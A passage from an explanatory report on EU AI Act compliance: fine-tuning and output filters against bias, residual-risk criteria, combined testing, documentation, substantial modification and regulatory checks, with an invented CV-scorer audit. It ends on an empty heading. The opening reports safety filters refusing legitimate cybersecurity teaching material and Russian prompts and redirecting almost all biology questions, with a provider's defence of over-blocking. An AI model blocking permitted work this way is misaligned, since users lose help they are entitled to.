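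The evidence for education is mostly complaints. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes some users who triggered the model's filter with cybersecurity teaching materials and others who triggered it with prompts in Russian. Over 30 reports appeared on one developer site in April 2026. Complaints can show what kinds of request a filter blocks, but not how often it blocks them, because nobody knows how many similar requests went through.

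Anthropic has defended blocking too much at first. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some topics to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they affected under 5% of sessions. These filters are much broader than the one that refused 0.05% of queries, and a session can contain many queries, so the two figures are not comparable.

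Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 initially redirected almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. The company then rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut redirected biology requests by about 85%, though that figure does not measure what share of harmless biology questions the filter still redirects. The company expected users to see far fewer redirections on everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means.

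Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a filter against biological weapons, where one miss could kill many people and a false alarm sends the user to a model that is still good. It is much weaker for a benefits agency, where one bad letter does limited harm and a claimant whose letter the filter stops can't turn to another agency. The fallback is still worth copying. When the filter stops a letter, the benefits assistant could send the file to a caseworker the same day.

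## Judging the remaining risk and keeping the evidence current

Fine-tuning does not remove all bias and filters do not stop every harmful output, so every provider releases its high-risk system with some risk remaining. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to judge this residual risk acceptable but does not define an acceptable level. The provider has to set one, show that the system stays within it, and check again when the model, the filter or the users change.

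### What draft standard prEN 18228 requires

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing a standard on this process, prEN 18228. The May draft, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for the risks they accept but does not specify an acceptable level. Similarly, the draft on bias, prEN 18283, leaves the metric and the tolerance to the provider.

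The provider sets criteria for each residual risk and, separately, for the overall residual risk. The provider of an assistant that drafts letters about benefits might accept at most one letter per million that discloses another person's diagnosis, and at most 20 per million that state a wrong amount. The overall criterion matters because small risks add up. Ten kinds of error, each at a limit of 20 per million, could together produce 200 harmful letters per million.

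If a risk exceeds its criterion, the provider applies controls in an order of priority like the one in Article 9(5), then verifies each control. The draft defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that the specified requirements have been fulfilled. This evidence can come, for example, from tests, inspections or document reviews.

A provider that relies on fine-tuning or a filter should verify that the released system contains the measure and that the measure works. A company could test a fine-tuned model thoroughly and then, through a configuration error, keep running the old one. The software around a filter can also fail, as it did in Anthropic's trial of its prototype.

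The draft builds on product safety practice and takes its definition of a risk management file from the standard for medical devices. This approach suits a wrong drug dose better than discrimination, because doctors can usually agree that a dose was dangerous, whereas reasonable people disagree about whether a five-point gap in shortlisting is acceptable. An annex to the draft covers how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative, so a provider can follow the draft without using it.

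The standards bodies may still change the text. Following the text gives no presumption of compliance until the EU cites a final version in its Official Journal.

### The case for and against a fixed limit

A single limit on residual risk would not fit all high-risk systems, because a filter's misses do far more damage in a triage assistant than in a school tutor. A fixed limit would also become outdated. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act ties its requirements to the state of the art, so the residual risk a provider may accept should shrink as techniques improve. A bias that nobody can remove today may be tolerable, but only until a reliable remedy exists.

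The main argument against leaving the level of acceptable risk open is that the provider then chooses it. The provider pays for each further reduction in risk, while rejected applicants bear the risk that remains, so the provider has a reason to accept too much. A CV screener with a gap of three percentage points and another with a gap of ten could both satisfy the draft, and applicants cannot choose which one an employer uses. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act gives no numeric thresholds for such harms, and that balancing them against the benefits of AI takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

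The case for not fixing an acceptable level of risk is strong for high-risk systems as a whole but much weaker within a single use. Regulators could set a figure for CV screening alone and treat it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, much as US agencies use the four-fifths rule. This would allow exceptions but stop each vendor from choosing its own starting point.

For now, the provider needs some other way to decide when to stop reducing the risk. Teichmann suggests a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the provider continues until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose that another round of fine-tuning costs €40,000 and narrows a gap in true positive rates from five points to three. If the tool screens 50,000 qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group each year, another 1,000 of them reach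 a recruiter in the first year, at €40 each, which is hardly disproportionate. If the tool screens only 500 such applicants, ten more reach a recruiter, at €4,000 each, and the provider has a better argument for stopping.

This principle is an interpretation. Article 9(5) refers to what is "technically feasible" and does not mention cost, so an authority could take a stricter view. Cost is also a poor defence if the remaining gap is unlawful. Teichmann expects residual bias that produces systematic discrimination to count as unacceptable.

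The law limits how far providers must go. The draft standard defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. A provider could therefore reasonably decline to edit a model's activations if the method has worked in only a few studies. Teichmann also notes that, under one of the Act's recitals, providers are encouraged but not required to give a model extra training against foreseeable misuse. This exemption covers only misuse, so it does not apply to a screener that ranks women lower in normal use.

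### Testing fine-tuning and the filter together

A provider that tests its model and its filter separately can multiply the results only if the filter detects the harmful outputs that remain after fine-tuning as easily as it detected those of the original model. Suppose fine-tuning cuts harmful outputs from 1,000 to 200 per million, and the filter missed 5% of the original model's harmful outputs. If it also misses 5% of the remaining 200, 10 harmful outputs per million reach users.

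| System | Harmful outputs produced, per million | Filter's miss rate | Harmful outputs that reach users, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 | No filter | 1,000 |
| Original model with filter | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Fine-tuned model | 200 | No filter | 200 |
| Fine-tuned model with filter, same miss rate | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Fine-tuned model with filter, harm harder to recognise | 200 | 30% | 60 |

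The remaining harm may well be harder to recognise. Fine-tuning is likely to remove open insults and crude stereotypes first, because they are the easiest to collect and label. It may leave subtler problems, such as one wrong fact in a courteous letter. The hate speech detection services that Hartmann and colleagues audited likewise tended to miss more hate when it was implied.

With a miss rate of 30%, 60 harmful outputs per million reach users, which is six times the provider's estimate and slightly more than the 50 that got through with the filter alone. If fine-tuning had only removed easy cases, the miss rate could be at most 25%, because the filter originally missed 50 harmful outputs per million and 200 remain after fine-tuning. A rate of 30% means that the fine-tuned model also produces some harmful outputs that the filter misses and that the original model did not produce, perhaps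 because it now phrases the same errors more politely.

The provider therefore has to test the two measures together, on outputs from the fine-tuned model. An old test set will not work, because its examples came from the original model. About 32 harmful outputs from each model are enough to distinguish a filter miss rate of 5% from one of 30%, at the usual significance level and power. But at a rate of 200 harmful outputs per million, the provider would have to label about 160,000 random outputs from the fine-tuned model to find 32 harmful ones. It is more practical to use prompts that tend to provoke errors, then weight the results to match normal traffic.

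Testing the whole system directly takes a similar effort. If the criterion is at most 20 harmful outputs per million reaching users, the provider needs to check about 150,000 random outputs that passed the filter and find none harmful to be 95% confident of meeting it.

Fine-tuning also reduces the share of stopped outputs that are harmful, so finding each harmful one takes far more review time. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter stops about 1,000 harmless outputs per million with either model. With the original model, it also stops 950 harmful ones, so nearly half of the outputs reviewed are harmful. With the fine-tuned model and a 30% miss rate, it stops 140 harmful ones, about one in eight of the outputs reviewed. The provider should therefore reconsider the filter's threshold after fine-tuning.

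The provider should also run the combined test by group. If the filter misses 5% of harmful letters in Finnish and 30% in Somali, Somali speakers receive harmful letters six times as often, even when the model produces them at the same rate in both languages.

### What the technical file should contain

Providers must draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for recruitment tools. They have not yet tested the toolkit in user studies, and few small companies could answer 488 questions well. For fine-tuning and filters, the essential evidence fits into a short table:

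| | Fine-tuning | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the choice | The harm it addresses, the alternatives tried and their results | The harm that remained after changes to the design, and why this type of filter suits it |
| Data | Where the examples came from, who set the target outputs, and the check for bias | The written policy, the labelled examples, who labelled them and how often they disagreed |
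| Results before and after, by group | The chosen fairness metric, accuracy and harmful outputs for the original and fine-tuned models | Harmful outputs that reach people with the filter off and on, false alarms and waiting times |
| Thresholds | The tolerated gap, and the cut-off score used in the test | The threshold for each category of harm, and how many false alarms the provider treats as equal to one miss |
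| Known failures | Groups too small to test, and any bias that grew | Languages, dialects and kinds of harm that the filter handles badly |

The file should also contain the combined test, the version of each component, and the name of the person who accepted the residual risk. Without version numbers, nobody can later tell which model a result describes.

Results need a margin of error. For example, an entry might record that a screener shortlisted 61% of qualified men and 54% of qualified women before fine-tuning, and 60% and 59% afterwards. The gap has fallen from seven points to one, well within a tolerance of five. But if the provider tested 400 qualified people of each sex, the margin of error on the second gap is about seven points either way, so the true gap could still be eight points. With 1,200 of each, the margin would be about four points, and the same result would support the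 claim that the gap is within tolerance.

Failed attempts belong in the file too. If the provider tried three values of the fairness penalty and chose the middle one, the results for the other two show how much performance the system would have lost with a further reduction in bias. They can also keep the next developer from repeating the experiment.

### What providers did in practice

Few providers seem to have kept evidence of this kind. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Twenty-six were with people whose organisations developed or used AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement or public benefits, and 12 were with outside experts.

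None of the providers or deployers in FRA's study assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most focused on data protection and, to a lesser extent, bias. Their measures varied widely, and in most cases FRA found it unclear why they had chosen a measure, how well it worked and whether anyone had tested it. In its announcement of the study, FRA (2025) called the approaches fragmented and their effectiveness unproven.

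Many organisations relied heavily on human oversight. They gave staff instructions or training videos, or told them clearly that the final decision was theirs. This oversight helps only if staff notice the system's errors, and people tend to trust a system that is usually right. A caseworker who approves 200 correct drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

FRA's list of measures interviewees mentioned includes representative data, regular bias tests, external audits and synthetic training data. The list does not include fine-tuning or content filters. The closest entry to a filter is a built-in mechanism that flags potentially inaccurate results for manual review.

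The study suggests that a provider looking for evidence from comparable systems will find little. The omission of these techniques does not prove that nobody used them, because the sample was small and not representative, the high-risk duties did not yet apply, and many of the systems may not have been language models. Nor does the lack of evidence show that the techniques are ineffective.

Interviewees who worked on hiring had the most experience with bias. One provider tested for ethnic bias by nationality, because CVs often omit ethnicity, and admitted that nationality was a poor substitute. Another warned that removing bias on one ground could have unknown effects on other grounds. Chand and colleagues found such effects when they measured several kinds of stereotype at once.

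### What a provider cannot learn about a third-party model

The gap in evidence is larger when a provider builds on another company's model. The vendor of a general-purpose model prepares two versions of its documentation. The full version details the training process and gives the reasons for the main design choices, but Punzi and colleagues explain that only national authorities and the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, are entitled to it. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version.

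According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the shorter version describes the model's intended tasks, its architecture, its inputs and outputs, what a company needs to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The list does not include bias results by group. The vendor can also withhold trade secrets. Its voluntary commitments add little, since Punzi and colleagues found that the documentation form in the EU's code of practice largely follows the same division.

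A provider of a CV screener can therefore measure a gap between men and women without being able to find its cause. The vendor's original data, the vendor's later training, or the provider's own prompt might be responsible. The provider also cannot predict whether the vendor's next version will have the same gap.

Six of the paper's authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that would benefit if vendors had to disclose more, but their account of the documents rests on the text of the Act, so anyone can check it. The practical damage is also smaller than it may seem, because the most important tests need no inside information. A provider can run matched pairs through a closed model and count selections by group. Punzi and colleagues also suggest removing one detail at a time from a CV and recording how the score changes. With an open model, the provider can also look inside the model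 to analyse which features influence the score.

Developers of open models may be exempt from preparing documentation for companies that build on their models, unless the model poses systemic risks. A provider that uses an open model may therefore have all its parameters but very little information about its training data.

The written agreement required by Article 25(4) can partly fill this gap. The Act provides for the AI Office to develop voluntary model terms for such agreements, but the Office has not yet published them, so small providers have to negotiate with much larger vendors on their own. The most useful terms would be advance notice of model changes, continued access to the old version while the provider tests the new one, and any bias test results the vendor already has.

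### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may take on duties for the model, for the high-risk system it builds, or for both. A separate test applies to each set of duties.

Under the Commission's compute threshold, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

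Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it with three passes over 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸, or 1/200,000 as much. To cross the threshold, the company would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens.

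Even above the threshold, the company only has to document its own changes and the new training data. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further training by that developer remains part of the same model's life cycle. The European Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, though it says they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

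None of this exempts a company from the duties for high-risk systems, which do not depend on compute. datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, lists three ways another company can take on a provider's duties under Article 25(1): putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

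A system's purpose can change without any training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and writes a prompt that makes it rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without altering any parameters. It is much less clear whether the same applies if HR staff occasionally use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates.

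### When an update requires a new conformity assessment

Before releasing a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment itself.

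CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes fine-tuning on different data, reconfiguring input or output filters, replacing guardrails and changing safety thresholds. A change's effect on risk matters more than the amount of code it alters.

The paper gives the example of a retailer that buys a CV screener for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Three smaller changes are harder to classify: periodically retraining the model on the latest twelve months of applications, adjusting the weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings, and a vendor update that replaces the underlying model.

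Changing the cut-off can make selection rates much less equal between groups, even if the model stays the same. In an invented example, group A's scores average 60 and group B's average 56, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 50, the tool shortlists 84% of A and 73% of B, a selection rate ratio of 0.86. With a cut-off of 70, it shortlists 16% of A and 8% of B, and the ratio falls to 0.51. A vendor that tested only the lower cut-off should either test the whole range that the tool's settings allow or restrict that range.

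Providers can reduce the burden of reassessment by planning changes in advance. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The definition's reference to foreseen changes suggests that scheduled retraining can qualify too. A plan might allow retraining every six months on the same kind of applications, provided that the gap in true positive rates stays within five points, accuracy falls by no more than one point, and the filter's miss rate on new outputs stays below 5%. The plan would not cover an update outside these limits. A plan that only reserved the right to "improve the model" would set no limits to assess.

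Large vendors would gain from a wide exemption for planned updates, and companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes CERRE's paper. The paper nevertheless warns that changes beyond the assessed limits could create new risks. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* announces plans for official guidance on substantial modification and a voluntary template for monitoring after release. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on the guidance.

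### Monitoring and re-testing after release

Every update needs some testing, even if it does not require a new conformity assessment. EU guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, allows providers to skip tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. Those aspects are fairly easy to identify when a provider changes a filter's threshold, because the model stays the same. Fine-tuning can affect any output, so a provider that skips a test afterwards needs a good reason.

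| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New fine-tuning of the model | Fairness metrics for all groups at risk, accuracy, harmful outputs, and the filter on the new outputs |
| New version of the underlying model | Everything, after retraining any adapter made for the old version |
| New filter, policy or threshold | Misses and false alarms by group, and the combined test |
| New cut-off score | Selection rates and error rates by group |
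| New language, region or type of job | All tests, on inputs from the new setting |

The filter appears in the first row because its performance can decline even when the filter itself hasn't changed. CERRE describes a similar problem in a hospital, where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model and improves it for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though that system is unchanged.

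Vendors of closed models sometimes change them with little notice. Punzi and colleagues recommend version control, a fallback and monitoring for unusual outputs. A provider could also run the same 1,000 matched pairs of CVs through the system every week and compare the results with those at release. This test works even after the provider has deleted its sensitive data.

Monitoring only how often the filter stops an output can miss a serious failure. For example, if the fine-tuned model produces 200 harmful outputs per million and the filter has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, the filter stops about 1,190 outputs per million. If an update raises the miss rate to 30%, it stops about 1,140. The total falls by only 4%, while the number of harmful outputs reaching users rises from 10 to 60 per million.

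To notice this, the provider has to examine outputs that passed the filter. A random sample would contain almost no harmful ones, so reviewers should concentrate on outputs that scored just below the threshold, led to a complaint or correction, or were flagged by a slower, more accurate filter. They should also check a small random sample to catch errors the other methods miss.

Deployers hold much of the other evidence. An employer knows whom it interviewed and hired, and a benefits agency knows which decisions claimants successfully appealed. The provider should agree with deployers on which totals they will send, how often, and for which groups. A rise in successful appeals from one group may reveal a problem months before a scheduled test does.

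The provider also has to decide in advance what it will do when a result exceeds its criteria. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which CEN-CENELEC repeats, includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a screener can be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. For lesser failures, the quickest remedy is usually to return to the previous version. The provider should restore the old model and the old filter together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new filter.

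## How regulators are expected to check the measures

Providers do all the work described so far on their own systems. For a CV screener, a credit-scoring tool or a benefits assistant, EU law does not require anyone else to examine that work before release. Public authorities can examine it afterwards, and in some cases can inspect the source code, but they will have to choose a few systems out of many.

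### Assessment before release

The Act has two conformity assessment routes for the systems listed in Annex III. In the first, internal control, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also confirms that it built the system, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

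The second route adds a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess systems. The notified body examines the same material and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests.

| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| CV screener, credit-scoring tool, benefits assistant, school tutor | The provider |
| Biometric system | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses internal control |
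| System covered by product law, such as medical software | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require assessment by a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the 2026 amendments, lists these as systems for remotely identifying people, sorting people into categories, and recognising emotions. Their providers cannot yet choose internal control, in which they assess their own systems, because most of the necessary standards do not exist.

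The amendments also require providers of systems that fall under both Annex III and product law to follow the product route. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, a notified body may therefore examine its dosing filter before any patient relies on it. Notified bodies already approved under product law can assess compliance with the AI Act's requirements too, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

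### What a market surveillance authority can demand

Each member state appoints at least one market surveillance authority for AI. For a bank's credit-scoring tool, this is normally the financial supervisor. The authority can begin a check on its own initiative, after a provider reports a serious incident, or after a complaint, which anyone may file.

Article 74 entitles the authority to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing, if necessary through remote access. These data sets include the examples and target outputs used to fine-tune a model, and the labelled texts the provider used to train a filter. The authority can also see the source code if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and has either exhausted the tests and checks possible with the data and documents or found them insufficient.

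Source code is of limited use for checking fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour through its parameters, and the code that runs the model can be short and generic. The Act explicitly allows a notified body to see a trained model's parameters as a last resort, but Article 74 mentions only source code. A provider could therefore argue that an authority has no right to the parameters. The authority could reply that the EU's general rules on product checks entitle it to any technical data it needs. The authority's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the question.

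Those general rules also let authorities inspect premises without notice and buy products under a cover identity. If an authority is missing information held by the vendor of a general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

An authority that finds a breach can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system, usually with a deadline of at most 15 working days. That is enough time to change a filter's threshold, but hardly enough to collect new examples, fine-tune the model and repeat all the tests. A provider that needs to retrain the model will therefore probably have to suspend part of the system in the meantime. The authority can also order measures against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

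### Requests from equality bodies

Market surveillance authorities mostly come from product safety, telecoms or data protection, and may know little about discrimination. Article 77 of the AI Act therefore gives a role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, once their government has named them. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a handbook for equality bodies, explains that these public bodies can obtain documentation that the Act requires when they need it for their work. If the documentation is not enough to show whether someone broke the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and take part in it.

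If an equality body receives complaints from older applicants who all applied through the same CV screener, it could ask for the provider's test results by age. If the provider tested only for bias by sex and ethnic origin, the equality body could ask for a test by age, which the applicants could not run themselves.

Before the 2026 amendments, an equality body could exercise the first right by asking the company directly. It now sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must provide the material without undue delay, obtaining it from the provider or deployer if necessary. This gives companies a single point of contact and requires the authority to cooperate with the equality body, but it also makes the equality body dependent on the authority's speed. According to the European Union's recitals, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies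 directly, so the loss of direct access will be greatest in countries where they have few such powers.

### The AI Office's wider role

The AI Office has supervised general-purpose models from the start. The amendments also made it the only supervisor of the providers of two groups of AI systems, a role that began on 2 August 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions that include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems from police forces and financial institutions. The second is very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built into them.

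A software firm that fine-tunes another company's model to screen CVs will usually answer to a national authority. If the model's developer sold its own CV screener, it would answer to the AI Office. The AI Office would also supervise the provider of a candidate-ranking tool built into LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. National authorities still supervise employers that use these tools, so a single rejected application may involve two authorities. A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

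The Office can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. This power is worded more broadly than Article 74 and probably covers parameters. The Office can also inspect premises, question staff, appoint outside auditors and order a company to keep its data. If a company offers commitments, such as retraining a model by a certain date, the Office can make them binding and close the case. It can fine companies and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day they fail to comply. It must publish these decisions, so other providers will learn what it considers inadequate.

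The Commission has drafted detailed rules for these proceedings. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, broadly supports the draft's safeguards for access to the case file and its rules on limitation periods. The institute asks for equal treatment of the parties on time limits and better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. This protection matters in bias cases because a company under investigation can see much of the file, and a former employee who reveals that the company hid a bad test result may be easy to identify from it.

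### Where the standards stand

EN 18286, the only harmonised standard in place, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the final version in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and it took effect on 14 October.

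The standards that would help an authority judge fine-tuning and filters are still drafts:

| Draft | Subject | Use in a check |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Whether the provider chose and verified its measures properly |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Whether it justified its metrics and tolerances |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | Whether the fine-tuning and test data are suitable |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Whether records from real use are good enough to analyse |
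| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Whether the reported accuracy is reliable |

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and the standards bodies then missed a second deadline that August, according to the European Parliament's research note.

### What a presumption of compliance changes

Providers may ignore harmonised standards, but they must then show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements. The authority has to understand the provider's solution and decide whether it is good enough. If a provider follows a cited standard, the authority presumes that the provider meets the corresponding requirement. It can then concentrate on whether the provider followed the standard, which is easier to check and takes less expertise. Mittelstadt gives this lighter burden as one reason regulators like standards.

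The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. CEN's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has chapters on testing, changes to systems, monitoring and serious incidents, but these concern the provider's procedures, so a provider can follow them all and still sell a CV screener that ranks women too low. The draft's annex on consulting affected people about fundamental rights is informative, which means providers don't have to follow it to meet the standard.

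A citation of the bias standard would matter more. If the final text still lets the provider choose its metric and tolerance, an authority can easily object to a missing bias profile but will struggle to challenge a five-point tolerance that the provider has justified. Evidence can rebut the presumption of conformity, and the presumption does not affect discrimination law, so a court could still rule against an employer whose screening system fully followed the standard.

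Manufacturers play the central role in writing the standards, according to Mittelstadt, while civil society groups often lack the money to take part and may attend only as observers. According to the ETUC newsletter, ongoing drafts are confidential. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that develop the standards. Her office investigates maladministration in EU institutions and cannot force the Commission to act.

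National members can send a draft back, as the first vote on EN 18286 showed. But people who learn of a draft only at the public comment stage can object to its wording long after the committee has made the main choices, such as whether to set a numerical limit on bias.

### Checking a fine-tuned CV scorer

No authority has checked a system under the high-risk rules yet, so this example is invented. A tool scores CVs, shortlists applicants and writes a short assessment of each one for the recruiter. The provider fine-tuned an open model to treat men and women more evenly. It also added a filter that holds back an applicant's file if the assessment seems to speculate about family plans or health. A recruiter must then release the file by hand, and many do so too late. The provider reports that the tool shortlists 60% of qualified men and 58% of qualified women, based on 1,200 of each. The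 provider tolerates a gap of five points.

The authority first repeats the provider's test, which requires the test CVs, the record of who was qualified, the test code and a copy of the system. It must also confirm that the model, prompt and filter are the same versions that customers use. With 1,200 people per group, the gap has a margin of error of about four points because a different sample of applicants could give a different result. The repeat uses the same applicants, so only randomness in the model's answers can change the result. A gap of six points instead of two would suggest that the provider had tested another version or reported its luckiest run. In this case, the authority gets the same result.

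The same step could fail for ethnic origin, because Article 4a requires the provider to delete data on it and bars other parties from accessing that data. Article 74 gives the authority full access to test data, and the Act does not specify how the two rules apply together. The provider can reduce the problem by keeping its invented CVs, its test code and the totals for each group.

Next, the authority writes new matched pairs, with names and CVs that the provider has never used. This shows whether the model learned to be fair in general or only on material like the provider's own. The authority needs an ordinary customer account and enough queries to detect the gap it is looking for, which can take several hundred or several thousand pairs. Buying the account under a cover identity is sensible because a provider could give a known test account a special version of the model, much as Volkswagen's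 diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. In this example, changing the names makes no difference to the results.

The authority then runs the provider's 2,400 CVs through four versions of the system and counts the qualified applicants whose files reach a recruiter in time:

| Version | Qualified men | Qualified women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no filter | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
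| Original model with filter | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| Fine-tuned model, no filter | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Fine-tuned model with filter | 59% | 53% | 6 points |

The filter undid most of the improvement from fine-tuning. The provider missed this because it tested the scorer without the filter. The matched pairs did not reveal it either, because both copies of a CV had the same career history. Given the margin of error, the six-point gap does not prove that the system exceeds its tolerance, but the provider can no longer claim to have shown that it stays within that tolerance.

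This comparison needs much deeper access than the matched pairs do, because someone has to switch off the filter and run the original model. Developers who trained an adapter can remove it, but those who changed all the parameters need to have kept a copy of the original weights. A provider that rents a closed model may depend on a vendor that has already retired the old version.

To find out why the filter widens the gap, the authority examines the files the filter held, which belong to 60 of the 696 shortlisted women and 12 of the 720 shortlisted men. If reviewers judge all 72 assessments harmless, the false alarm rates are 8.6% for women and 1.7% for men. The authority can then change one phrase at a time. If replacing "returned from maternity leave" with "returned from a sabbatical" releases the file, the filter is reacting to a fact in the CV, not to speculation. For this test, the authority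 needs to send texts straight to the filter and see its scores and threshold. It also has to send assessments that do speculate about family plans, because the fine-tuned model may write too few to measure the filter's miss rate.

The last step is to compare these results with logs from real use. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the provider or employer, whichever controls the logs, must keep them for at least six months. Useful logs would contain the version, the score, the filter's decision and the time at which a recruiter released the file. Until there is a standard, providers largely decide these details. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging, was still a draft in mid-2026.

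Logs rarely record who was qualified, so the authority can compare only the share of all men whose files reached a recruiter with the share of all women. If the logs also omit sex, the authority could guess it from first names, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. If the groups are the same size and 10% of the guesses are wrong in each, the measured gap is 80% of the real one. A real gap of six points would be measured as 4.8, just inside the tolerance. Asking the employer to count by sex from its own records is more reliable.

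The logs can differ from the test results even when the provider tested properly. The employer may have raised the cut-off score, or its applicants may differ from those in the test. The authority could not have learned this from the provider's file.

### What queries from outside cannot show

An outside researcher or journalist can usually do only the second of these steps. More access makes more of them possible:

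| Access | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Queries through a customer account | Run new matched pairs and invented applicants |
| Scores, and direct access to the filter | Measure the filter's misses and false alarms by group |
| Old and new models, with a switch for the filter | Measure the effect of each measure |
| Parameters | Look for information about sex or ethnic origin inside the model |
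| Documents, test data and logs | Repeat the provider's tests and compare them with real use |

A tester who can only query the system and gets no answer about an applicant cannot tell whether the model gave a low score or the filter held the file. In the example, fine-tuning and the filter changed the gap in opposite directions, and such a tester would see only their combined effect. The tester also could not find out whether the provider had rejected a fairer version because it was slightly less accurate.

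Testers also learn little about rare failures from queries. If a tool writes one harmful assessment in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 ordinary queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The provider may limit the number of queries or notice the unusual traffic.

Deeper access also has limits. Tripathy and Buckmann found racial information inside a model that made even-handed decisions, so an authority could not treat the presence of such information as proof of discrimination. Queries and logs are better evidence of a biased outcome than parameters are. With queries, the tester also does not have to trust the provider's documents.

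### The dispute over self-assessment

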